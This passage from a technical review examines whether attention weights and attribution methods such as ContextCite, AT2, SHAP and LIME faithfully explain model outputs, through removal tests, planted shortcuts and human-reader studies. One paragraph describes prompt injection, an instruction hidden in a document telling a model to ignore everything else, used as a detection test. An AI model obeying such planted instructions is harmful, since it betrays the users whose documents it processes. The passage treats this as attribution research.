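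To see what ordinary training produces, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head from 40 random starting points. All reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on sequences like those in training, but most did not attend mainly to the last unmatched bracket. They measured the distance between different runs' attention patterns on one sequence of 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between attention weights.

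| Patterns compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Trained models with position information | 2.20 |
| Trained models without position information | 2.27 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained models with a fixed, minimal first layer | 0.24 |

The patterns of accurate models therefore differ almost as much as random ones do, though this does not mean that each pattern is random. The random patterns spread their weight over many tokens, which keeps the distances between them small. If two models each put all their weight on a single token, their patterns would differ by 2 at every bracket where those tokens were different, and by up to about 30 over the whole sequence. The proof is stronger evidence than the distances, because it shows directly that the correct answer does not require a particular attention pattern.

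The last row shows that a sufficiently constrained model can learn nearly the same attention pattern every time. Even then, changing the learning rate or the encoding of the brackets led to other patterns, most of which did not track the last unmatched bracket.

Wen and colleagues trained models on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on sequences of 400 to 500. Models whose matching brackets cancelled more completely were more accurate on the longer sequences, and adding a penalty for incomplete cancellation during training improved the results. Measuring cancellation required value vectors as well as attention weights, so the attention pattern alone would not have revealed it. These models are far smaller than language models, and the researchers do not rule out that readable attention patterns can emerge elsewhere.

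### Attention and effect in recent models

Several papers from 2026 look for the same gap in newer models. Two of them, *Semantic Gravity Wells* and *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, compare attention with behaviour without changing the attention weights. The first studies instructions that forbid a language model to use a particular word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it didn't, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so they could hide a few that behave differently.

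*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five messages inserted into a model's context. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only message that did have an effect ranked third in attention. Messages with more surprising wording seemed to receive more attention. Because the messages also differed in content, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention, but it does show that attention poorly predicted which message would work.

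Other researchers intervene inside the model. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number-theory task, with inputs at numbered positions. Activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and measures the change in its output, had the largest effect at position 31. That position received less than 1 per cent of the attention in the head listed for comparison. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten with the largest effects. At a coarser level, the attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions mattered most.

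Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studies a model with 0.6 billion parameters that uses a softmax to average over earlier layers as well as over tokens. The layer weights also sum to 1 and can be interpreted the same way as attention weights. Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell on a simple look-up task. The results below are for the inputs to the small networks that process each token separately.

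| Source | Average weight | Fall in log probability when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Original embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block of layers | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The embedding has less than half the weight of the current state but five times its effect. The two sources with the lowest weights also have the least effect, so the ranking is wrong only at the top. The result comes from one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that the problem lies in weighted averages generally.

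A change in attention may also leave the output unchanged. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) presents a method that deliberately alters attention, and notes that this alone does not show that the output has changed. Its experiments therefore pair each measurement of attention with a comparison of what the model generates.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) set out to run such a test on four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information across a sentence. To increase attention to these tokens, they added a constant of up to 2 to the tokens' raw attention scores in every head and layer.

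Dangal and Shakya describe the result as a 16 to 24 per cent increase in attention mass. This is a relative increase in the average weight on these tokens, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model, not a share of all attention. The increase is small for such a strong intervention. Adding 2 to a raw score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a head that gives these tokens a tenth of its attention, their weights should become about four and a half times as large. They checked the increase only for tokens five positions back, although most of the results concern longer distances.

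They found no significant improvement in two models, mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in a third, and signs of harm in the fourth, which they tested with only two random seeds. They conclude that attention weights largely describe a model's computation and do not drive it. But they report the outcomes as changes in "degradation", which elsewhere in the paper means the fall in attention weights with distance. If it has that meaning here, the experiment measured only attention, not behaviour. Even a clear null result would apply only to this crude change, which pushed every head in the same direction. More targeted changes can alter a model's output. When Kamath and colleagues removed one feature from the keys, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally".

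Dangal and Shakya base their second argument on a memory test that did measure behaviour. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed about 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Right name ranked first at a distance of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
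| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

OPT loses the least attention over distance and remembers the most names, while GPT-2 loses the most attention and remembers the fewest. OPT's lead over LLaMA therefore fits what the loss of attention would predict, although the paper describes it as the opposite. Because the three models also differ in size, depth and training, this agreement isn't evidence that attention causes better memory, but the test doesn't support the claim that the two are unrelated either.

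## Tests that remove or plant the evidence

Changing the weights inside a model shows only indirectly which words in the text led to the output. A more direct test is to remove the highlighted words and run the model again. If the highlights are faithful, removing those words should change the output more than removing others.

### Four measures of removal

Two of the standard measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define them by the model's confidence in the class it originally predicted. Let $c(S)$ be this confidence when only the words in $S$ are present, $N$ the full text and $H$ the highlighted words. Then

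$$\text{comprehensiveness} = c(N) - c(N \setminus H), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = c(N) - c(H).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so lower is better. Hase and colleagues average each metric over highlights covering between 5 and 50 per cent of the text.

Two related measures apply to language models that write a response. The top-k drop is how much the log probability of the response falls when researchers remove the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the input, so it tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. Researchers remove random parts of the input many times, and each time they add up the scores of the remaining parts to forecast the response's probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between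 these forecasts and the actual probabilities.

We can work all of this out for the three-word review. We define confidence as the output with its sign reversed, so that a bad review has positive confidence, and compute the LDS over all eight masks.

| Scores | Top word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | plot | −0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Weighted contributions | dull | 0.73 | −1.70 | 0.93 |
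| Shapley values | dull | 0.73 | −1.70 | 0.87 |

Removing "plot", the word attention picks out, makes the verdict more negative, so attention's comprehensiveness is negative. "Dull" alone produces a stronger verdict than the full review, so its sufficiency is negative, which is a very good score.

### ContextCite and averaged attention

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use LIME's approach to find which sentences of a document led a language model to make a particular statement. They remove about half of the sentences at random each time and use the lasso to fit the linear surrogate to the log odds of the statement. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on a document of 98 sentences, 32 ablations were enough because only two sentences mattered much.

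The ContextCite paper compared its method with several that need less computation, including attention weights averaged over all heads and layers. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The two models have the same general design, so a user could not have known which model's attention heat map to trust without running the ablations.

### One coefficient per head

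Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that the averaging was the problem. In their main example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a report on an American football game and lists the distances of three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to exactly those numbers in the report, while other heads attend to unrelated words. A seemingly arbitrary token has the highest average score over all heads. *RCStat* (2025) gives a similar example, where the best head in one layer picks out the right number but the average over that layer also highlights several unrelated tokens.

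Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source $s$, which may be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s).$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. Each head has one coefficient, $\theta_{\ell h}$, which is the same for every text. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is equivalent to averaging attention over the heads, and adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects of random ablations.

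Training AT2 takes 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. A surrogate like ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every new statement, so it would use as many runs after roughly 2,000 explanations. Once trained, AT2 produces an explanation in less than half the time of a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning. On both the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each example with many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly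 as well as those learned from the task itself.

Attention weights therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the effects of ablations, but averaging across heads hides it. The weights alone do not show which heads are informative. AT2 learns this from ablations, and without them it reduces to the same average that failed on Phi-3.5-mini.

The formula is also limited because all tokens in a head share one coefficient, which assumes that they have equal pushes within that head. With only one head, as in the three-word review, any positive coefficient still puts "plot" first. AT2 can succeed in a large model if some heads attend mainly to tokens whose information they pass on. Such heads are probably useful for summarising a document or answering questions about it, since much of the response repeats material from the text. AT2 might do less well when the model has to weigh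 evidence for and against a verdict.

The kind of ablation also matters. ContextCite deletes sentences from the text, while AT2 trains on ablations that block all attention to the removed tokens. Blocking attention to a token that no head attends to cannot have any effect, so this kind of removal is linked to attention weights by construction.

### Why a straight-line forecast works

ContextCite and AT2 both predict the effect of an ablation by adding up scores. The proof by Leemann and colleagues does not rule this out, because each prediction only has to hold for versions of a single text with parts removed. In the Antarctica example, removing both important sentences changed the log odds by nearly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

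Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured ContextCite's LDS on three language models. It was 0.90–0.97 for questions about a single Wikipedia article, 0.85–0.94 for news summaries, and 0.77–0.87 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The HotpotQA scores may be lower because some facts are useful only when another is also present, which a sum cannot represent. The LDS is a fairly lenient test because it uses only the order of the outcomes. A surrogate can score well and still misjudge the size of every effect.

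### Scores that match their own test

Trinh and colleagues point out that removal tests favour methods built on removal. The top-1 drop is close to what leave-one-out calculates, and the LDS is close to what ContextCite optimises. On all three datasets with Qwen3-8B, a fast approximation of leave-one-out had 1.6 to 2.0 times ContextCite's top-1 drop, while ContextCite had the higher LDS. But on LLaMA 3 8B, ContextCite led on nearly everything, so the match between method and test doesn't by itself decide which method scores higher. AT2 has the same advantage over averaged attention, and contribution weights had a similar one when the test removed value vectors.

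Trinh and colleagues are mainly concerned with facts that the model already knows. Suppose a document correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a software library, and the model learned this in training. Deleting the sentence leaves the answer unchanged, so the sentence scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. To test this, they trained models further on texts about computer security and compared the rankings of passages before and after this training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56.

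By the definition in *ContextCite*, a low score is correct for a passage that did not change the answer, although such scores have been called unfaithful. The case is harder when the model reads the passage but could have given the same answer without it, because a removal test cannot distinguish that passage from one the model ignored. Attention weights might show that some heads read the passage, but not that the answer depended on it.

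### Highlights against random words

A large drop after removal may also be weak evidence about the highlights, because deleting almost any words can disturb a model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compared each highlight with random highlights of the same size. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, the sentiment of full reviews, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news stories. Each highlight covered the 20 per cent of tokens with either the highest attention, averaged over all heads and layers, or the highest gradient scores.

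Their test is a form of sufficiency. It keeps the highlighted words, removes the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{highlight}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}.$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In their worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", which score 0.72 on their own. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If this is higher than the retention of 46 out of 50 random highlights, the win rate is 92 per cent.

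Basu and Chakraborty then replace the other words with words from unrelated texts, excluding any that would reveal a label. The text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 per cent. They call this "weakly faithful", although by their own thresholds a win rate above 60 per cent is faithful. The same two words look much better under deletion than under replacement.

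The same thing happened in the experiments, sometimes on a much larger scale.

| Win rate of attention highlights | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, full film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |

In 15 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the win rates under deletion and replacement were within four points of each other. The largest gap, 44 percentage points, is in the first row, for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs. Gradient highlights in that case had a win rate of 84 per cent under deletion and 83 per cent under replacement, so attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement.

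Neither deleting words nor replacing them is clearly the right way to remove text. Deleting four fifths of a long review leaves scattered fragments, which may be why replacement gave higher win rates on full reviews for most models. Replacement keeps the length, but the new words can add meaning. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any difference between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

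Under deletion, highlights had a win rate below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 settings, four involving attention and 14 involving gradients. Basu and Chakraborty describe all 18 as worse than random, but about half had win rates between 45 and 50 per cent. Since a tie counts as a loss, even a random highlight could score slightly below 50. The clearest failures came from gradients. In four short film reviews, the gradient scores of Llama 3.1 picked out function words such as "a" and missed adjectives such as "gorgeous", and every random highlight did at least as well.

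In deletion tests on film-review sentences, attention beat gradients in all seven models, with an average win rate of 57 per cent against 47. The lead is not very stable. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 a shorter prompt for the same task, attention's win rate fell from 73 to 43 per cent, below the 55 per cent for gradients.

They also ran a version of the test on BERT, with LIME included. On film-review sentences, LIME's highlights kept 62 per cent of the prediction, while attention's kept 40 per cent. On full reviews the order reversed: LIME's kept 18 per cent and attention's 39 per cent.

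For the sentence pairs, people had marked the words that justified the correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much each highlight overlapped with these words and compared the overlap with the win rate. In three models, the correlation was between −0.02 and +0.03. Highlights that overlapped more with the marked words were no more likely to pass the removal test, as expected if plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset with only 350 to 500 usable texts per model, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. GPT-2 is also a poor test case. It chose correctly among three answers only about a third of the time, about what guessing would achieve, so there is little reason to expect it to use the words people consider decisive.

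### Inputs unlike the training data

Sentences like "Gorgeous seductive" are rare in training data, so the output may change for that reason alone, as Bastings and Filippova warned. Hase and colleagues find this objection incomplete. They argue that, for one particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output. However, the size of the change can depend on factors unrelated to what the model learned.

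They imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a mask token, which never occurred in the training data for this task. The model's output for this token depends largely on random starting values and training settings. Suppose two training runs both give "dull" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "dull" is then 0.05 in one model and 0.75 in the other, even if the two treat every real word identically.

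Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and compared how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they blocked attention to the words or replaced them with a mask token. Accuracy was often lower, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, when they deleted the words, set their embeddings to zero, or averaged over words proposed by another model.

A more effective remedy was to train the model on such inputs. For each training example, the researchers added a copy with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

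Explanations often scored worse on the retrained models. On one set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get on ordinary models because strange inputs can push confidence to 0 or 1. But the retrained models were also trained to answer from fragments, and may have learned to rely on several clues where one used to be enough, which could partly explain their lower scores.

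Retraining raises the question of which model the explanation describes. Basu and Chakraborty make this objection to a related method that adapts a model to altered inputs before testing it. Because an auditor wants to know about the model people use, Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave it unchanged. They instead use replacement words to try to make the inputs less strange.

The objection would not apply if the deployed model had been trained this way from the start, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, with anything from none to all of a text masked, so a missing word is a normal input. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Validity* requires that the model was trained on the kind of change that defines the score. *Agreement*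 requires that the scores predict the effect of a change.

Training with masks ensures validity for masked words, but not agreement. If two words are each enough to produce the output, both still score zero, as in leave-one-out, so the scores wrongly predict that masking both will change nothing. A model trained to fill gaps may also infer a masked word from its context. Masking then resembles the conditional payoff function, and a predictable word can score low even if the model relies on it when it is present.

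### Planted shortcuts

With removal tests, researchers have to infer which words mattered. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting the decisive words. They insert invented tokens at random positions in some of the training texts and let these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In a second version, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. In a third version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

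Two checks confirm that a model uses the shortcut. On new texts where the shortcut sets the label, a model trained with the planted tokens must almost always be right, and one trained without them must do no better than chance. BERT and a recurrent network (LSTM) passed both checks, with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy when trained with the tokens and 50 per cent when trained without them. An explanation should then rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for film-review sentences (1 is perfect).

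| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token plus context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token plus context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
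| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient is the best method for BERT and the worst for the recurrent network, where it typically finds only one of the two tokens. A good result on one architecture is therefore little evidence that a method will work on another. Implementation details matter as much as the choice of method, since taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of its length reduces the single-token result for BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.

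LIME's results also depend on which token replaces the removed words. On the token-plus-context shortcut, LIME found 88 per cent of the planted tokens in BERT with the unknown-word token as the replacement, and 62 per cent with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the unknown-word token appeared when BERT was trained on the task, but the mask token did not. If so, LIME missed evidence that the model demonstrably used because the altered inputs were unfamiliar to it.

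Planted shortcuts are fairly easy to find because a few artificial tokens completely determine the label. In ordinary reviews, the evidence is spread over many words, and the test cannot show whether a method divides credit among them correctly. The test also left out attention weights, so it does not directly measure how often they would identify a clue known to be decisive.

Prompt injections provide a similar test for language models that write text. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, such as an order to ignore everything else, and the model follows it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method, ContextCite, on handwritten and automatically optimised injections. It ranked the planted instruction as the most influential part of the document more than 95 per cent of the time.

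## Studies of human readers and applied work

A method can reliably find planted clues without helping the person who reads its highlights. Sun uses "utility" for how well an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Researchers usually measure utility by asking people to predict what a model will do.

Experiments that ask people to guess a model's answers can mislead if people see the highlights while they guess. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a trivial method that highlights the first word of a text for one answer and the second word for the other. Anyone who noticed the pattern would guess perfectly and learn nothing about the model. To prevent this, the researchers show explanations only during a learning phase and test people without them. In an early result in favour of attention, Treviso and Martins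 found attention highlights useful for predicting a model, but their participants could see the highlights when they guessed.

### Guessing and editing

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, recruited 173 crowdworkers to study models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify only about 60 per cent of these reviews correctly, while BERT classifies 90 per cent correctly, so participants had few intuitions of their own to rely on. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience the review described. They could see the confidence change as they typed. Highlights appeared only in training, after the guess.

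Each group had about 25 people. Two groups saw LIME or Integrated Gradients highlights for BERT. Two others saw words highlighted according to the coefficients of a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. One of these two groups also saw a list of the 20 words most strongly linked to each answer.

| Help during training | Correct guesses | Fall in BERT's confidence at test (points) | Answers reversed at test |
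|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear imitation and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved guessing. The word list clearly improved editing. The evidence for the linear highlights alone is weaker, because the 95 per cent interval for their effect on confidence includes zero, running from −0.7 to +10.7 points.

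Participants paid attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67 per cent of first word substitutions fell on the top fifth of highlighted words, but these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients helped people reverse more answers in training (24 per cent against 15), but the advantage disappeared once the highlights were removed. Readers of a local explanation have to work out what carries over to the next review, whereas the word list gave them that information directly. No additive model can match a transformer on every text, but the one behind the word list gave the same answer as BERT on 88 per cent of reviews, which was enough to be useful.

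### Attention highlights for student models

Unlike the experiment with hotel reviews, the one by Pruthi and colleagues included attention. It also replaced most of the human participants with student models, which can learn from thousands of examples. The teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews. Each student learned to imitate the teacher's answers from training reviews in which the most important 10 per cent of tokens were marked. The table shows how often students gave the teacher's answer on new, unmarked reviews.

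| Marked tokens | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 4,000 reviews | Recurrent student, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

This is one of the best results for attention in the literature. The BERT students in the table had to match their own attention weights to the marked tokens, which might favour marks taken from attention. But the recurrent student, which has no attention weights and learned to predict the marks as a second task, also benefited from the attention marks. With 4,000 reviews, though, random marks produced 4.7 of the 7 points gained, so much of that improvement did not depend on which words were marked.

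LIME ranked near last for most students but first in removal tests on the same teacher, with a comprehensiveness of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for Integrated Gradients. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the advantage that removal-based methods usually have in such tests. The student test is also biased, because the teacher classified 93.5 per cent of reviews correctly. A student that learns which words express sentiment will therefore nearly always agree with the teacher, even if the teacher relied on other words. Attention may have ranked first in the student test because it marks words that are informative for the task, which Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simple network also measured.

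Pruthi and colleagues then gave 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with the model's answers and highlights, and asked them to predict its answers on 20 more. The model had got half of the reviews wrong, so that workers could not predict its answers from sentiment alone. Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69 per cent of the time, those with LIME 68 per cent, and those with random highlights 75 per cent. With only ten people in each group, none of these differences is statistically significant. An earlier study by Hase and Bansal, which gave people 16 or 32 examples, also found no clear benefit from any of the five methods it tested on text.

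A larger experiment suggests that bad highlights can be worse than none. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 online participants tried to predict the decisions of image classifiers after a short training phase. Some received uninformative explanations, to check whether any explanation at all would make people try harder. These participants predicted the decisions less well than those who received no explanation. Random highlights showed no such effect in the film-review study, but that study was too small to rule one out.

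### What people like and trust

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by study design with help from XLNet, a transformer. The experts saw the model's predicted category and its probability. In most conditions, they also saw words highlighted according to last-layer attention, averaged over heads. They rated the probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. For systematic reviews, they rated the highlights 2.58 when high-attention words had darker backgrounds and 1.75 when those words were marked with bars underneath.

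The two displays used the same kind of weights, so the gap between them reflects their design. The low ratings also don't show that the weights were unfaithful. XLNet was right about 97 per cent of the time, and an expert who can rely on the predicted category has little use for highlights. Carvallo and colleagues didn't test any other attribution method, so the experts might have rated SHAP just as low.

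Some studies measure whether people recognise the subject of an image, not whether they understand the model. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw only the parts of a photograph that an explanation marked as important, and tried to name the object. They succeeded 90 per cent of the time with MorphoSHAP, a version of SHAP for images, and 92 per cent with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map. But they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15 per cent. If a classifier recognised boats by the surrounding water, a faithful explanation would show water, and participants would fail to name the boat.

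Professional users can misread these tools too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use the SHAP software and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They observed 11 people at work and surveyed 197. According to Kumar and colleagues, many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

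In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 participants who had used LIME or SHAP said the explanations did not tell them enough to deal with a new case, though the separate counts for the two methods add up to 35. With SHAP, participants with more machine learning experience gave more correct answers.

### Choosing between explanations that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

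Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Rank agreement, the share of words that hold the same position in both lists, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two methods that picked the same 11 words but ordered them at random would, on average, put one word in the same position, for a rank agreement of 0.09. Krishna and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they say it covers more than 90 per cent of the top words.

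The rank correlations over all words, which are easier to interpret, ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and from 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. On images divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.90. None of the models was a transformer, and Krishna and colleagues did not test attention weights.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations for a model that rates defendants as low or high risk. When the explanations in a pair disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. Most of the reasons they gave did not depend on what the model did. About a third concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition, and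 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations at work, 86 per cent used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Such measurements may not settle the matter, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* describes similar conflicts between the metrics themselves. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This helps practitioners, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

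### Attention and SHAP around Tokyo's stations

In *Ring-based Spatial Transformer*, Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the number of walking trips within 800 metres of a railway station. They divided the area around each of 100 Tokyo stations into eight rings, each 100 metres wide, and treated each ring as a token. A ring's input is its floor area for 15 building uses, such as commerce or education, which makes 120 features per station. After three layers of attention, the model averages the eight resulting vectors and makes its prediction from the average.

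The innermost ring had the highest attention score in the last layer (0.155), but only one of its 15 features, detached housing, was among the 20 with the largest average SHAP scores. The outermost ring had five of the 20, including the top-ranked feature, commercial floor area. Nakayama and colleagues say they cannot explain why the ring with the most attention contributes so little.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. An even split among eight rings would give each 0.125, and the lowest score was 0.113. If contributions were simply attention times push, the ring with the lowest attention would contribute more than the innermost ring if its push were only 1.4 times as strong.

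The attention and SHAP results may not conflict, because attention gives scores to eight rings while SHAP gives them to 120 features. If the other 14 features of the innermost ring averaged 0.02, they would total 0.28, more than the 0.22 total for the four outermost-ring features in SHAP's top ten. Even such sums can mislead, because positive and negative scores may cancel at individual stations.

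A fair comparison would treat each ring as one player. The eight rings have only 256 subsets, so the Shapley values can be computed exactly. With the 50 background stations and 20 test stations that Nakayama and colleagues used, this takes 256,000 model runs, which is very little computation for a model with about 49,000 parameters. If the innermost ring still scored low, there would still be several possible explanations.

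| Possible explanation | Check | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Small value effect | Set the ring's last-layer value vectors to zero and keep the attention weights | Predictions barely change |
| Dilution | Block attention to the ring, with and without rescaling the other weights | Predictions change mainly with rescaling |
| Attention follows position | Give all rings the same average contents | The innermost ring still gets the most attention |
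| Choice of reference input | Replace the ring's contents with an empty ring | Its score rises |
| Correlated inputs | Train the model again several times | Credit moves between rings while accuracy stays similar |

Dilution is probably a minor factor. In the one-layer formula, deleting a token with 15.5 per cent of the attention changes the output by only 0.18 times the distance between the token's push and the output. SHAP also replaces a ring's contents without deleting the ring, and it never changes the part of the ring's vector that encodes distance from the station. If the model attends to the innermost ring because of this distance code, that ring draws the same attention away from the others in every comparison, and its SHAP score leaves this effect out.

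The reference input could matter more. SHAP replaces a station's features with those of other stations, so it measures only what differs between stations. If the innermost ring added the same amount to every prediction, its score would be zero. The innermost ring also has only a fifteenth of the outermost ring's area, so many building uses may be missing there at most stations, and replacing a zero with another station's zero doesn't change the prediction.

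Correlated inputs are another strong candidate explanation. Stations with many shops in one ring probably have many in the next. The 80 training stations are too few to determine which of the 120 features a model should use, so two models could make similar predictions from different rings. Because the first two layers mix the rings, high attention to the innermost position in the third layer may have little to do with the buildings next to the station.

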